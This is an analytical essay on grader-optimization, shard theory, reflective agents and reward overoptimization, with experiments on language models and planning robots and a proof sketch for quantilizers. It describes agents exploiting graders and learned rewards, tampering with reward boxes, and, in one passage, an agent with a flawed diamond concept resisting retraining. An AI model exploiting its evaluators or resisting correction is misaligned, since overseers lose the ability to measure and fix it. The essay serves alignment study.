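A grader is any procedure that assigns scores to plans or outputs. Turner uses the term grader-optimization for designs in which the agent's main or only aim is a high score from a grader. For example, an agent might look for the plan that a simulated panel of experts would expect to yield the most diamonds. The grader doesn't have to exist physically, so an agent could aim for the plan that Albert Einstein would rate highest if he thought about it for a while.

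Using a grader in training is different from grader-optimization. Developers might reward a robot whenever it touches a diamond, and the robot might come to want diamonds, rewards or something else. Ordinary planning isn't grader-optimization either. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a rating to make a decision. They would be a grader-optimizer if their only goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun.

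Turner explains the difference with a story about a mother whose son misbehaves at school. In one version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well. In the other, she makes him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the boys value-child and evaluation-child. At first, both study.

Evaluation-child then learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans more highly if they involve him. So the boy works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. As the boy becomes more intelligent, he finds larger errors. Eventually he discovers that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes his model of his mother return a rating of ten million, where ordinary good plans get an eight or a nine. Value-child has no reason to draw the symbols, because drawing them is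 not hard work.

Turner concludes that wanting diamonds and wanting high ratings for diamond plans are very different goals. Two people, one obsessed with pink diamonds and the other with white ones, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an agent that wanted only high ratings might make none. He blames the design rather than the complexity of human values, because a superintelligent agent could also exploit a grader that rated plans for tasks as simple as petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe.

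Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that was secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat more intelligent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the case against such designs was much weaker. He argued that a good grader could evaluate a plan and all the reasoning behind it. It could reject plans to search for errors in the grader, or plans to make the agent more intelligent without also improving the grader.

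Foster replied that even if the grader rejects many bad plans, it must still rate some honest plan above every deceptive plan the agent can find. An agent that wants only a high score will choose a deceptive plan if it scores higher than every honest one. Shah's proposals would make deceptive plans rarer, but they don't guarantee that none of them scores highest.

Exhaustive search creates a similar problem even for an agent that is not trying to trick anyone. If it compares every possible plan, it will consider the ones its scoring rule overrates most. Turner acknowledges that some rules are immune, such as one that gives a score of 1 to a single, exactly specified plan and 0 to everything else. But to write such a rule, the designer must already know which plan to carry out, and the point of a very capable agent is to find plans that people could not have specified.

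### How reflection is supposed to help

Turner describes value-child at school, where his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite before class. He predicts that if he stays with them, he will keep thinking about games and daydream through his maths lesson. Because he cares about working hard, this prediction makes him want to leave, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. He has noticed that one line of thought would lead to less work and avoided it, without comparing every possible way to spend the morning.

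The general argument starts from the observation that an agent's values influence what it decides to think about next, just as they influence its other decisions. Suppose an agent that values diamonds has a free hour. It could work on its methods for making diamonds, or it could imagine, in detail, a superintelligence trying to persuade it that some strange plan would yield an enormous number of diamonds. If it imagined this, it might be convinced and rate the plan extremely highly.

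Before it begins, however, the agent can predict that thinking the plan through would leave it mistaken and produce few diamonds. It therefore rates thinking it through low, even though it would rate the plan itself very highly once persuaded. It spends the hour on its production methods instead. Evaluation-child would make the opposite choice, because he wants the high rating even though it is undeserved.

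This argument requires the agent's quick estimate of a line of thought to be more reliable than the conclusion it would reach by following it. People are sometimes in this position. Someone who knows they sign bad contracts in high-pressure sales meetings can decline an invitation to one without hearing the offer. But they won't know to decline if the invitation appears to come from a friend who wants to have lunch. Similarly, reflection protects an agent only from traps it can recognize in advance.

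Turner accepts that value-child could still make serious mistakes. He agreed with one critic that the boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. The boy would be badly overrating a plan, but out of ignorance and not because he was looking for ways to fool himself.

A greater difficulty for the argument is that one shard may mislead another. Turner describes a person who wants to buy a golden laptop because they desire luxury. The person also dwells on how the purchase would help the economy, which makes the plan appeal to their altruism. He compares this to motivated reasoning. Here the agent does search for a flattering description of a plan, even though no part of it values being wrong. Turner expects the problem to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough to reconcile its values, but he doesn't show that it would.

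### Turner's planning procedure

Turner illustrated the idea with a short piece of pseudocode, a program outline that is not meant to run. The agent in it has a world model, which predicts the consequences of plans, and a diamond shard, which rates those consequences.

1. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, predicts what would happen and records the diamond shard's rating.
2. The world model suggests five changes to the plan, drawn from the kinds of changes that the agent has learned to think of.
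3. The agent goes through the suggestions, predicts the consequences of each and adopts a change if it raises the rating.
4. The agent carries out the plan and stops if it has finished. Otherwise it returns to the second step.

Carrying out a plan may involve starting another search, such as one for a better way to make diamonds. The diamond shard therefore also rates plans about how to plan. Turner called the pseudocode preliminary and said it leaves a lot out. The third step looks up the consequences of the old plan instead of the changed one, apparently by mistake.

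The procedure contains no separate check for self-deception. It relies on the agent considering few plans at a time, drawing them from experience, and rejecting a dangerous search when it predicts bad consequences. The agent can still move gradually towards a plan it overrates. If it keeps revising its plan until no suggestion raises the rating, it will end up with a plan it rates higher than any similar one. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot did unlimited damage through small improvements of this kind. The agent is safer if it stops early, or if its suggestions rarely lead towards plans it misjudges.

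Shah thought the pseudocode looked like an ordinary planner, in which one part suggests plans, another rates them, and the loop exists only to raise the rating. He asked why this was not grader-optimization. Turner answered that a grader-optimizer would rate a plan by how high the output of its diamond-rating system would be after the plan, whereas the agent in the pseudocode rates a plan by how many diamonds there would be. A plan to corrupt the rating system would raise that output without producing more diamonds, so the grader-optimizer would accept it and Turner's agent would reject it.

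Turner also argued that the two agents would think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a business owner come up with different ideas, as well as judging ideas differently. Similarly, an agent that earned its rewards by raising a rating would have learned tricks for raising ratings, while one that earned them by making diamonds would have learned ways to make diamonds.

Shah agreed that an agent's history matters, but he said that Turner's comparison took the safer history for granted. If a robot puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and the developers reward it because they don't notice, training may produce an agent that wants pictures of diamonds. Turner conceded that he had no satisfactory general definition of grader-optimization, and he relied mostly on examples. Shah thought that replacing the learned suggestions with a direct search for the highest rating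 would be more dangerous, but only because the agent would then consider a different set of plans.

### How much search can a self-check withstand?

In a simple model, the chance that an agent adopts a bad plan depends heavily on how many plans it considers. Suppose that one in every 10,000 plans it might think of is badly overrated, and that these plans always receive higher ratings than accurately rated ones. An agent that considers n independently drawn plans will then adopt a bad one with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. If the agent also has a self-check that catches 99% of the bad plans, only one plan in a million is both bad and undetected.

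| Plans considered | Risk without a self-check | Risk with a self-check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 5% |
| 5 million | Almost 100% | 99% |

In Turner's procedure, 20 plans would take four rounds of suggestions, and the risk is small even without a self-check. This matches his remark that he doesn't expect to die from a mistake when he chooses between three research projects. With the self-check, the agent can consider about a hundred times as many plans at the same risk. But if the rate of detection is fixed, the risk still grows as the agent considers more plans. To keep the risk at 1%, the self-check must catch 99.8% of bad plans if the agent considers 50,000 plans, and 99.998% if it considers 5 million.

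An agent's ability to reflect might improve along with its ability to search, since a more intelligent agent would probably understand its own weaknesses better. It could avoid whole families of plans, such as any that involve imagining a persuasive superintelligence, without inspecting them one by one. It could also test a plan on a small scale and count the diamonds before continuing. However, its ability to detect bad plans may not improve as fast as its search expands. It can consider more plans just by running on more computers, but it needs evidence to discover its own weaknesses, and the plans it most needs to catch may be unlike any it has seen.

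Adding self-checks helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the agent considering 5 million plans adds another self-check that also catches 99% of bad plans. If the two checks' errors are independent, the risk falls from 99% to 5%. If the new check catches only half of the bad plans that get past the old one, the risk is still 92%. If both miss exactly the same plans, the risk stays at 99%.

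Turner's agent uses the same world model to predict the results of a plan and the results of thinking about that plan, so errors in the two predictions are probably not independent. If the model wrongly predicts that a new factory will produce diamonds, the agent will rate the factory highly and see no danger in thinking about it. Any warning must come from knowledge that the error hasn't affected.

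Turner discusses an agent whose flawed concept of a diamond makes it respond very strongly to plans that produce certain diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. He argues that the agent can know about this flaw in the abstract and predict that pursuing such a plan would not lead to diamonds. This is plausible if the agent also understands the chemistry of diamonds and uses this knowledge when it reflects, but much less plausible if the flawed concept is its only way to recognize diamonds, because it would then count the bacteria as diamonds in every prediction.

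An agent that cares about results can also decide how long to search. Suppose that honest plans have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution, that the agent rates them accurately, and that a bad plan has a true value of −100. Without a self-check, the agent does best if it considers about 40 plans, which gives an average result of about 1.75. With 1,000 plans, the average falls to about −6.6. With the 99% self-check, the agent does best if it considers about 2,500 plans, and the average is 3.2.

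So an agent may have good reason to stop searching even when considering another plan takes no time or effort. This supports Turner's claim that a reflective agent would not look at as many plans as possible. But the agent has to know roughly how common and how harmful the bad plans are. It can't learn this from its own ratings, since a badly overrated plan looks like the best one it has found.

The frequency of one in 10,000 is arbitrary and might vary a lot between agents. An agent that mostly adapts plans from experience might almost never think of a bad plan. Bad plans would be far more common if an opponent supplied misleading plans or observations. Turner accepts that somebody who controlled what value-child sees could fool him, and claims only that the boy would not look for ways to fool himself.

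### Can an agent be smarter without fooling itself more?

Turner answers one objection in an imaginary dialogue with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The imagined Soares grants that an AI might have a strong diamond shard, but says that becoming smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner replies that an agent that cares about diamonds does not want to become "smart" in a way that leads it to deceive itself, so it will not carry out an upgrade if it can predict that effect.

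Turner's imaginary opponent answers that the AI must then solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner agrees that the AI faces a version of the problem but expects it to succeed, because it has advantages that human designers lack. One, which Foster mentioned, is that an AI can run exact copies of itself, while people would have to design a new mind. Copying preserves the agent's values but doesn't make it more intelligent, and the objection is about agents that become more intelligent.

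Shah was less optimistic about self-improvement. He suggested that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves because they weren't careful enough. An agent can want to keep its judgement intact without knowing which changes would damage it. Turner's reply works for upgrades whose effects the agent can predict, so the disagreement is largely about whether the agent's ability to predict those effects would keep up with its other abilities.

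Another objection is that nobody can avoid the optimizer's curse. A correspondent told Turner that an agent that knows about the curse should still choose the plan it expects to be best, so knowing changes nothing. This is correct when the options share a prior and their estimates are equally noisy, because Smith and Winkler's correction then doesn't change the options' ranking.

Turner replied that a small error is not the same as the largest possible one, and that an agent with some understanding of its own decision-making can concentrate on plans it is less likely to misjudge. The earlier comparison of five familiar projects, each worth 10, with five obscure ones, each worth nothing, supports him. An agent that trusts all ten estimates usually picks an obscure project and averages about 1, while an agent that ignores the obscure projects gets 10. However, the second agent has to know which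 of its estimates are unreliable, and Yudkowsky objected to the Bayesian remedy on the grounds that this knowledge can be wrong too.

Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, offered a different explanation of why a reflective agent would limit its search. He supposed that the agent is loyal to an idealized utility function, U, which it can't compute directly and so estimates with an imperfect evaluator. When the agent considers searching widely for the plan that its evaluator rates highest, it can use that same evaluator to work out that the search would find plans with high ratings but low values of U, so it rejects the search. It can also replace its evaluator if it expects a new one to estimate U better.

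Turner thinks the idealized function is unnecessary, at least for describing people. In his view, a person is "shards all the way down" rather than a set of crude impulses with a sophisticated utility function behind them. He thinks the same influences that make someone want candy can also make them distrust their judgement about candy.

Hebbar's account defines an error as a gap between the evaluator's rating and U. Turner does not use U, so he needs another standard for errors. For a value such as making diamonds, he can use the number of diamonds a plan would actually produce. A standard is harder to find for values like friendship or fairness, where a person's considered judgement may be the only test. Turner acknowledged that he had no general rule for which inputs count as deceptive, though he thought the question was tractable. Hebbar's version also shows that an agent could avoid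 fooling itself and still have a utility function.

### Maximizers that care about the world

Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, described a maximizer of this kind in 2011. Abram Demski, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later explained the idea while discussing work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on agents that can modify themselves. Suppose a box calculates how well an agent is doing and issues rewards. An agent that tries to maximize its future rewards has a reason to tamper with the box once it understands how the box works.

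The solution is for the agent to predict the future each plan would lead to and evaluate those futures with the box as it is now. If the agent considers altering the box, it predicts a future with an altered box and no additional diamonds. The present box does not score that future any higher, so the agent leaves the box alone. It still chooses the plan with the highest score, so it is a maximizer.

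Turner replied that his argument is not about tampering. Evaluation-child also applies his model of his mother directly to possible futures, and he can find plans that the model overrates without changing it. This is a fair answer if the boy ultimately wants a high rating from the model. But it doesn't cover a maximizer whose utility is the actual number of diamonds and which uses ratings only to predict that number.

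A plan that misleads such a maximizer about diamonds is bad by the maximizer's own standard. If it can choose which plans to think about, it has the same reason as value-child to avoid misleading ones. Foster came close to saying this when he wrote that an agent that wanted its plans to have good real outcomes, and not just high evaluations, would no longer fit the label of grader-optimizer.

| Agent | What it aims at | Can it choose which plans to consider? | Attitude to its own rating errors |
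|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-child | A high rating | Yes | Looks for them |
| Exhaustive maximizer | Diamonds | No, it compares them all | Doesn't want them but selects for them |
| Reflective maximizer | Diamonds | Yes | Tries to avoid them |
| Value-child | Hard work | Yes | Tries to avoid them |

Many classical thought experiments describe an exhaustive maximizer. One example is the diamond maximizer proposed on Arbital, which has unlimited computing power and does not reflect on its own thinking. These assumptions were meant to simplify the problem, but Turner objects that they may have made it impossible to solve, because they exclude an agent that decides what not to think about. This is a good criticism of the idealization, but it applies to exhaustive and unreflective search, and an agent with limited computing power could maximize a utility function without searching that way.

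Contextual values may still help in practice. Developers might find it easier to train an agent with many partial influences on its behaviour than to give it a utility function that refers to the world correctly. An agent whose shards check one another might also notice errors that a single evaluator would miss, provided the shards don't make the same mistakes. But these claims are about training and reliability, and the logic of reflective avoidance doesn't depend on them.

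### Mistakes by the agent's standard and by ours

An agent can succeed completely by its own standard and still do something that people did not want. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, but the agent's concept of a diamond also includes cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation. If the agent fills a warehouse with cubic zirconia, it has produced what it values, so it has not overrated its plan. Reflection gives it no reason to regret the result, even though the programmer would say it had exploited a loophole.

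Yudkowsky's example of microscopic smiling faces is of this kind. The machine's only goal was to produce things that count as smiles, so it does not wrongly believe that it has made people happy. Avoiding self-deception therefore protects an agent from part of the optimizer's curse but does not prevent edge instantiation. A reflective maximizer with the wrong utility function would produce the tiny faces more reliably because it would make fewer mistakes.

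Turner answers that an agent whose values differ from ours need not search for the places where they conflict. If a child likes mocha and a parent prefers latte, the child isn't searching for drinks the parent would dislike. Turner accepts that an agent that valued only paperclips would systematically choose plans that were bad for people, but he attributes this to competition for power and resources, not to the optimizer's curse. Shah describes an intermediate case, an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work instead of hard work in general, so he enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. The boy isn't deceiving himself, but that doesn't settle how much harm such near misses would do.

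Reflection can also make a wrong value harder to correct. Turner expects value-child to protect his commitment to hard work as he grows up, because he would work less hard without it. The agent with the mistaken concept of diamonds has the same kind of reason to keep it. If the programmer offered to retrain the agent to tell diamonds from cubic zirconia, the agent could predict that it would then make less of what it currently values, so its diamond shard would count against accepting.

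## What happens in experiments when a learned reward is optimized only a little?

In most experiments, optimizing a learned reward improves the true quality of the results at first, then makes it worse as optimization continues. The turning point depends largely on how much the reward model has learned from people's judgements. On some robot tasks, no amount of optimization was safe, because true performance fell as soon as the robot began to search. All of these experiments vary how hard a system optimizes one score, so they are better evidence about mild optimization than about contextual values.

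### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, each with some probability of being acceptable to the user. The reward model's score is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that people happened to reward in the training data, perhaps a confident tone.

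| Answer | Baseline probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer C is the worst of the three but has the highest reward. The model rarely produces it, and across the model's ordinary output the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88. A developer who tested the reward model only on typical answers would therefore think the reward model was good.

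Suppose the developer now trains the language model to maximize its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the baseline. This is the trade-off from Goldilocks' Law with β = 1/λ, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. The solution multiplies each answer's baseline probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Gans works out the baseline and the limit, and the same formula gives the values in between.

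| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from B to A, which raises both reward and acceptability. Once B has almost disappeared, training can raise the reward further only by replacing A with C. Each replacement raises the reward by 0.02 and lowers acceptability by 0.5. Between the peak in acceptability and the limit, the average reward rises by only 0.02 while acceptability falls by 0.46. Someone watching only the reward would see steady progress with diminishing returns.

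Best-of-n sampling behaves similarly. Keeping the highest-scoring of four answers gives an average acceptability of 0.84. With 100 answers, there is an 87% chance that C appears at least once and is chosen, and the average drops to 0.47.

The collapse depends on C's reward being slightly higher than A's. If C's spurious feature were 0.9 instead of 1.0, its reward would be 0.60, and stronger optimization would bring acceptability steadily closer to 0.9. The example shows how acceptability can rise and then fall, but only experiments can show how often an answer like C occurs with real reward models.

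### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements in language models, and later researchers have largely reused their design. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold reward of the resulting answers.

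One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score almost four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

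Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in gold reward is

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

The values of a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first and b how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

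For instance, if a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-n sampling would do best at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall back to zero at about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n is a weak form of optimization in this sense, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable for very small amounts of optimization, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, which they acknowledge is probably wrong.

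Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. A KL divergence of 10 nats therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Better reward models allowed more optimization. With larger proxies, the gold reward peaked higher and declined more slowly. More data had the same effect, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy more in this experiment. The experiment compared only two sizes of language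 model, neither capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, as in Gans's example, raised the proxy score the model reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. The penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point but does not improve its answers at a given distance.

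Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not explain the fall, since the gold reward would then keep rising with the proxy score, as it did in the earlier example with 100 options. Their interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

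If this interpretation is right, collecting new feedback during training should help. If developers retrain the reward model at k evenly spaced points, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an additional gain of b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same after each retraining and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction experimentally.

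### Removing the reward model

If the trouble comes from exploiting a grader, developers might hope to avoid it by training without one. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model without a separate network to score its output. The best known, direct preference optimization, takes pairs of answers that people have compared and adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

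Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with three of these methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven settings for how far each model could move from its starting point. They measured how often GPT-4 rated a model's summary above the one in the dataset. Models allowed to move farther often did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse during the rest of the first pass.

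The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fits about equally well. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods, identity preference optimization, which trains the model toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one.

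These methods have no grader to exploit, but their training objective constrains only the relative probabilities of answers in the dataset. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one judgement that the first is better than the second and one that the second is better than the first. The objective is satisfied whenever the first two answers are equally probable. A model can therefore satisfy it by giving each of them 50%, or by giving almost all its probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged, and splitting the rest equally between the first two. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task and found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

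Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, but it still fits a single implicit reward. The reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. Removing the separate reward model is therefore not enough to avoid overoptimization.

### How far more feedback raises the peak

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They find that the highest true reward a system can reach grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

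The researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n sampling with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, with error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

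This is strong evidence that returns to feedback diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not distinguish √(log M) from log M, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to find each peak, and a developer without it would have to guess when to stop optimizing.

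The formula comes from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

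The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log(pM). Optimizing less leaves information unused, and optimizing more adds nothing the data can support. For best-of-n sampling, K is roughly log n − 1, so n can grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The theory explains why the gains stop but not why they reverse. The proof that a system can approach the ceiling uses an ideal proxy, which gives each answer the best estimate of its true reward that the data allow. This proxy includes the correction that Smith and Winkler recommended for the optimizer's curse, so optimizing it harder never lowers the average true reward. Declines occur because actual reward models give worse estimates than the ideal proxy. The experiments support the formula even though their gold rewards were not normally distributed, but nobody has yet tested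 it with human judgements or full reinforcement learning.

### A robot that plans with a learned reward

A language model's answer is finished once somebody has selected it. A robot that plans selects again at every moment, and each choice affects the situations it meets next. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that use a learned reward in this way. At every step, the planner does the following:

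1. It starts from the plan of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour.
2. It creates 256 variations of this plan by adding random noise, each covering the next 20 steps.
3. It scores every variation with the learned reward and gives more weight to those with higher scores.
4. It takes the first action of the weighted average and then plans again.

A temperature determines how strongly the weights favour high scores. Gentle search uses a temperature of 3, and hard search uses 0.01, which comes close to picking the highest-scoring plan. In the main experiments, the planner predicts movements with the simulator itself, so its predictions contain no physics errors. The table shows the true return, which can be compared only within a row.

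| Task and training data for the reward | Imitation alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic comparisons | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human comparisons | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
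| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic comparisons | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search did worse than gentle search in every row. The same planner usually did very well when it knew the true reward (last column), so search is not harmful in itself. In hopping, however, even the true reward led to falls because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead, so a flawed reward explains only part of the loss there.

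The human comparisons produced the most striking failure. One of the two researchers judged 300 pairs of video clips without knowing the true ranking. The researcher could not choose between the clips in 55 pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. The resulting reward model was the most accurate of all on new comparisons, at 97%. The imitation policy had opened the drawer every time, but with hard search the robot pulled at the air in front of the handle, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

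The pairs that the person could not tell apart seem to have mattered most. When the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Removing 55 pairs at random gave the same result, but without the 55 that the person could not tell apart, hard search never opened the drawer. A planner that compares slight variations of one plan needs information about small differences, which are the hardest for people to see.

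Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem. The drawer model trained on 500 synthetic comparisons ranked 88% of new pairs correctly, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true returns across the variations the planner was choosing between. In Gans's example, too, the reward looked reliable on typical output but failed on the output that optimization produced.

Even gentle optimization sometimes lowered the true return. Within each task, the change in true return roughly followed a curve of the form a d − b d², the same shape as for best-of-n sampling. The return rose and then fell for running and hopping, rose throughout for opening a window, and, with 500 comparisons, fell from the start for the drawer and the plate. More data helped with the drawer, where search began to raise the return at around 1,200 comparisons. With the plate, hard search still cut the return from 977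 to 319 even with 2,000 comparisons. The return can rise at first only if the learned reward ranks the available plans better than chance, and some of these reward models barely did.

Of the several remedies Bakshi and Bose tried, collecting comparisons from the planner's own attempts helped most. When half of the 500 drawer comparisons came from those attempts, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. It reached 975, above the imitation policy's return, when the planner also lowered the scores of plans on which five separately trained reward models disagreed.

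The safest remedy was to measure how well the reward model ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and to search less if the ranking was poor. When the true return was used to judge those pairs, this planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate and kept 86–94% of the imitation policy's return. When it used the reward model trained on human comparisons, it did not search at all. The drawback of this caution was a smaller gain on the window task, where searching would have helped.

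This is a simple version of what Turner expects from a reflective agent, which searches less where it knows its judgement is poor. It also has the weakness we would expect from the earlier discussion of self-checks. When the person whose comparisons had trained the reward model also judged the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher judged them, the planner barely searched and succeeded in all 10. A statistical correction for the pairs that the first person had called ties also raised the planner's success to 10 of 10.

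These results come from small networks in simulation. Crowd workers supplied the comparisons for running and hopping, but the two researchers made all the human judgements about the drawer. Most figures are averages over 10 or 20 runs. The difference between 0 and 20 successes is too large to be chance, but the amount of data that makes search safe will differ from task to task.

### One score or many values

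None of these experiments tests the kind of agent that shard theory describes. In each, a single score ranks answers or plans, explicitly or implicitly, and the researchers vary how strongly it influences the outcome. The results support the claim that stopping well short of the maximum can avoid most of the damage, but they don't show whether an agent with many contextual values would stop short on its own.

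The language model experiments also measure only what the models write. A fall in true quality after reinforcement learning means that training rewarded the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model is trying to get a high score or has picked up habits, such as writing long answers, that earned high scores in training. Turner's distinction between using a grader in training and wanting a high rating from it applies here. Habits like these can also lower quality, so an agent whose values came from overoptimized training could behave poorly without ever looking for a loophole.

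The robot planner is closer to the agent in the classical arguments, because it consults the learned reward whenever it acts and scores every plan it generates. Turner would expect that design to fail as it did. To test his alternative directly, researchers could train two agents on the same data, one with a single learned reward and one with several learned influences that are active in different situations. They would then let both agents consider more and more plans and compare the true results.

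As with self-checks, the second agent's advantage would depend on its influences making different mistakes. Bakshi and Bose's five reward models shared many of their errors because they learned from the same comparisons, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Contextual values that all came from the same flawed feedback might also share errors.

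## What can be proved about limited optimization of a flawed proxy?

Some limits on optimization guarantee that a flawed proxy adds only a bounded amount of harm, whatever the flaw is. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee if extreme errors are common enough. Proving that optimization does some good is harder and always requires an assumption about how the proxy and the true objective differ.

### Quantilizers

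Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a substitute for the maximizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. A quantilizer needs a trusted baseline distribution over actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. It imitates the baseline when q is 1 and approaches a maximizer limited to actions the baseline could produce as q approaches zero.

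Its main guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let D(a) be the baseline probability of action a. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's, or 100 times when q = 0.01. The derivation makes no assumptions about the proxy, so the bound would hold even if an adversary had chosen it. Goldilocks' Law, by contrast, guarantees only that some helpful proxy exists.

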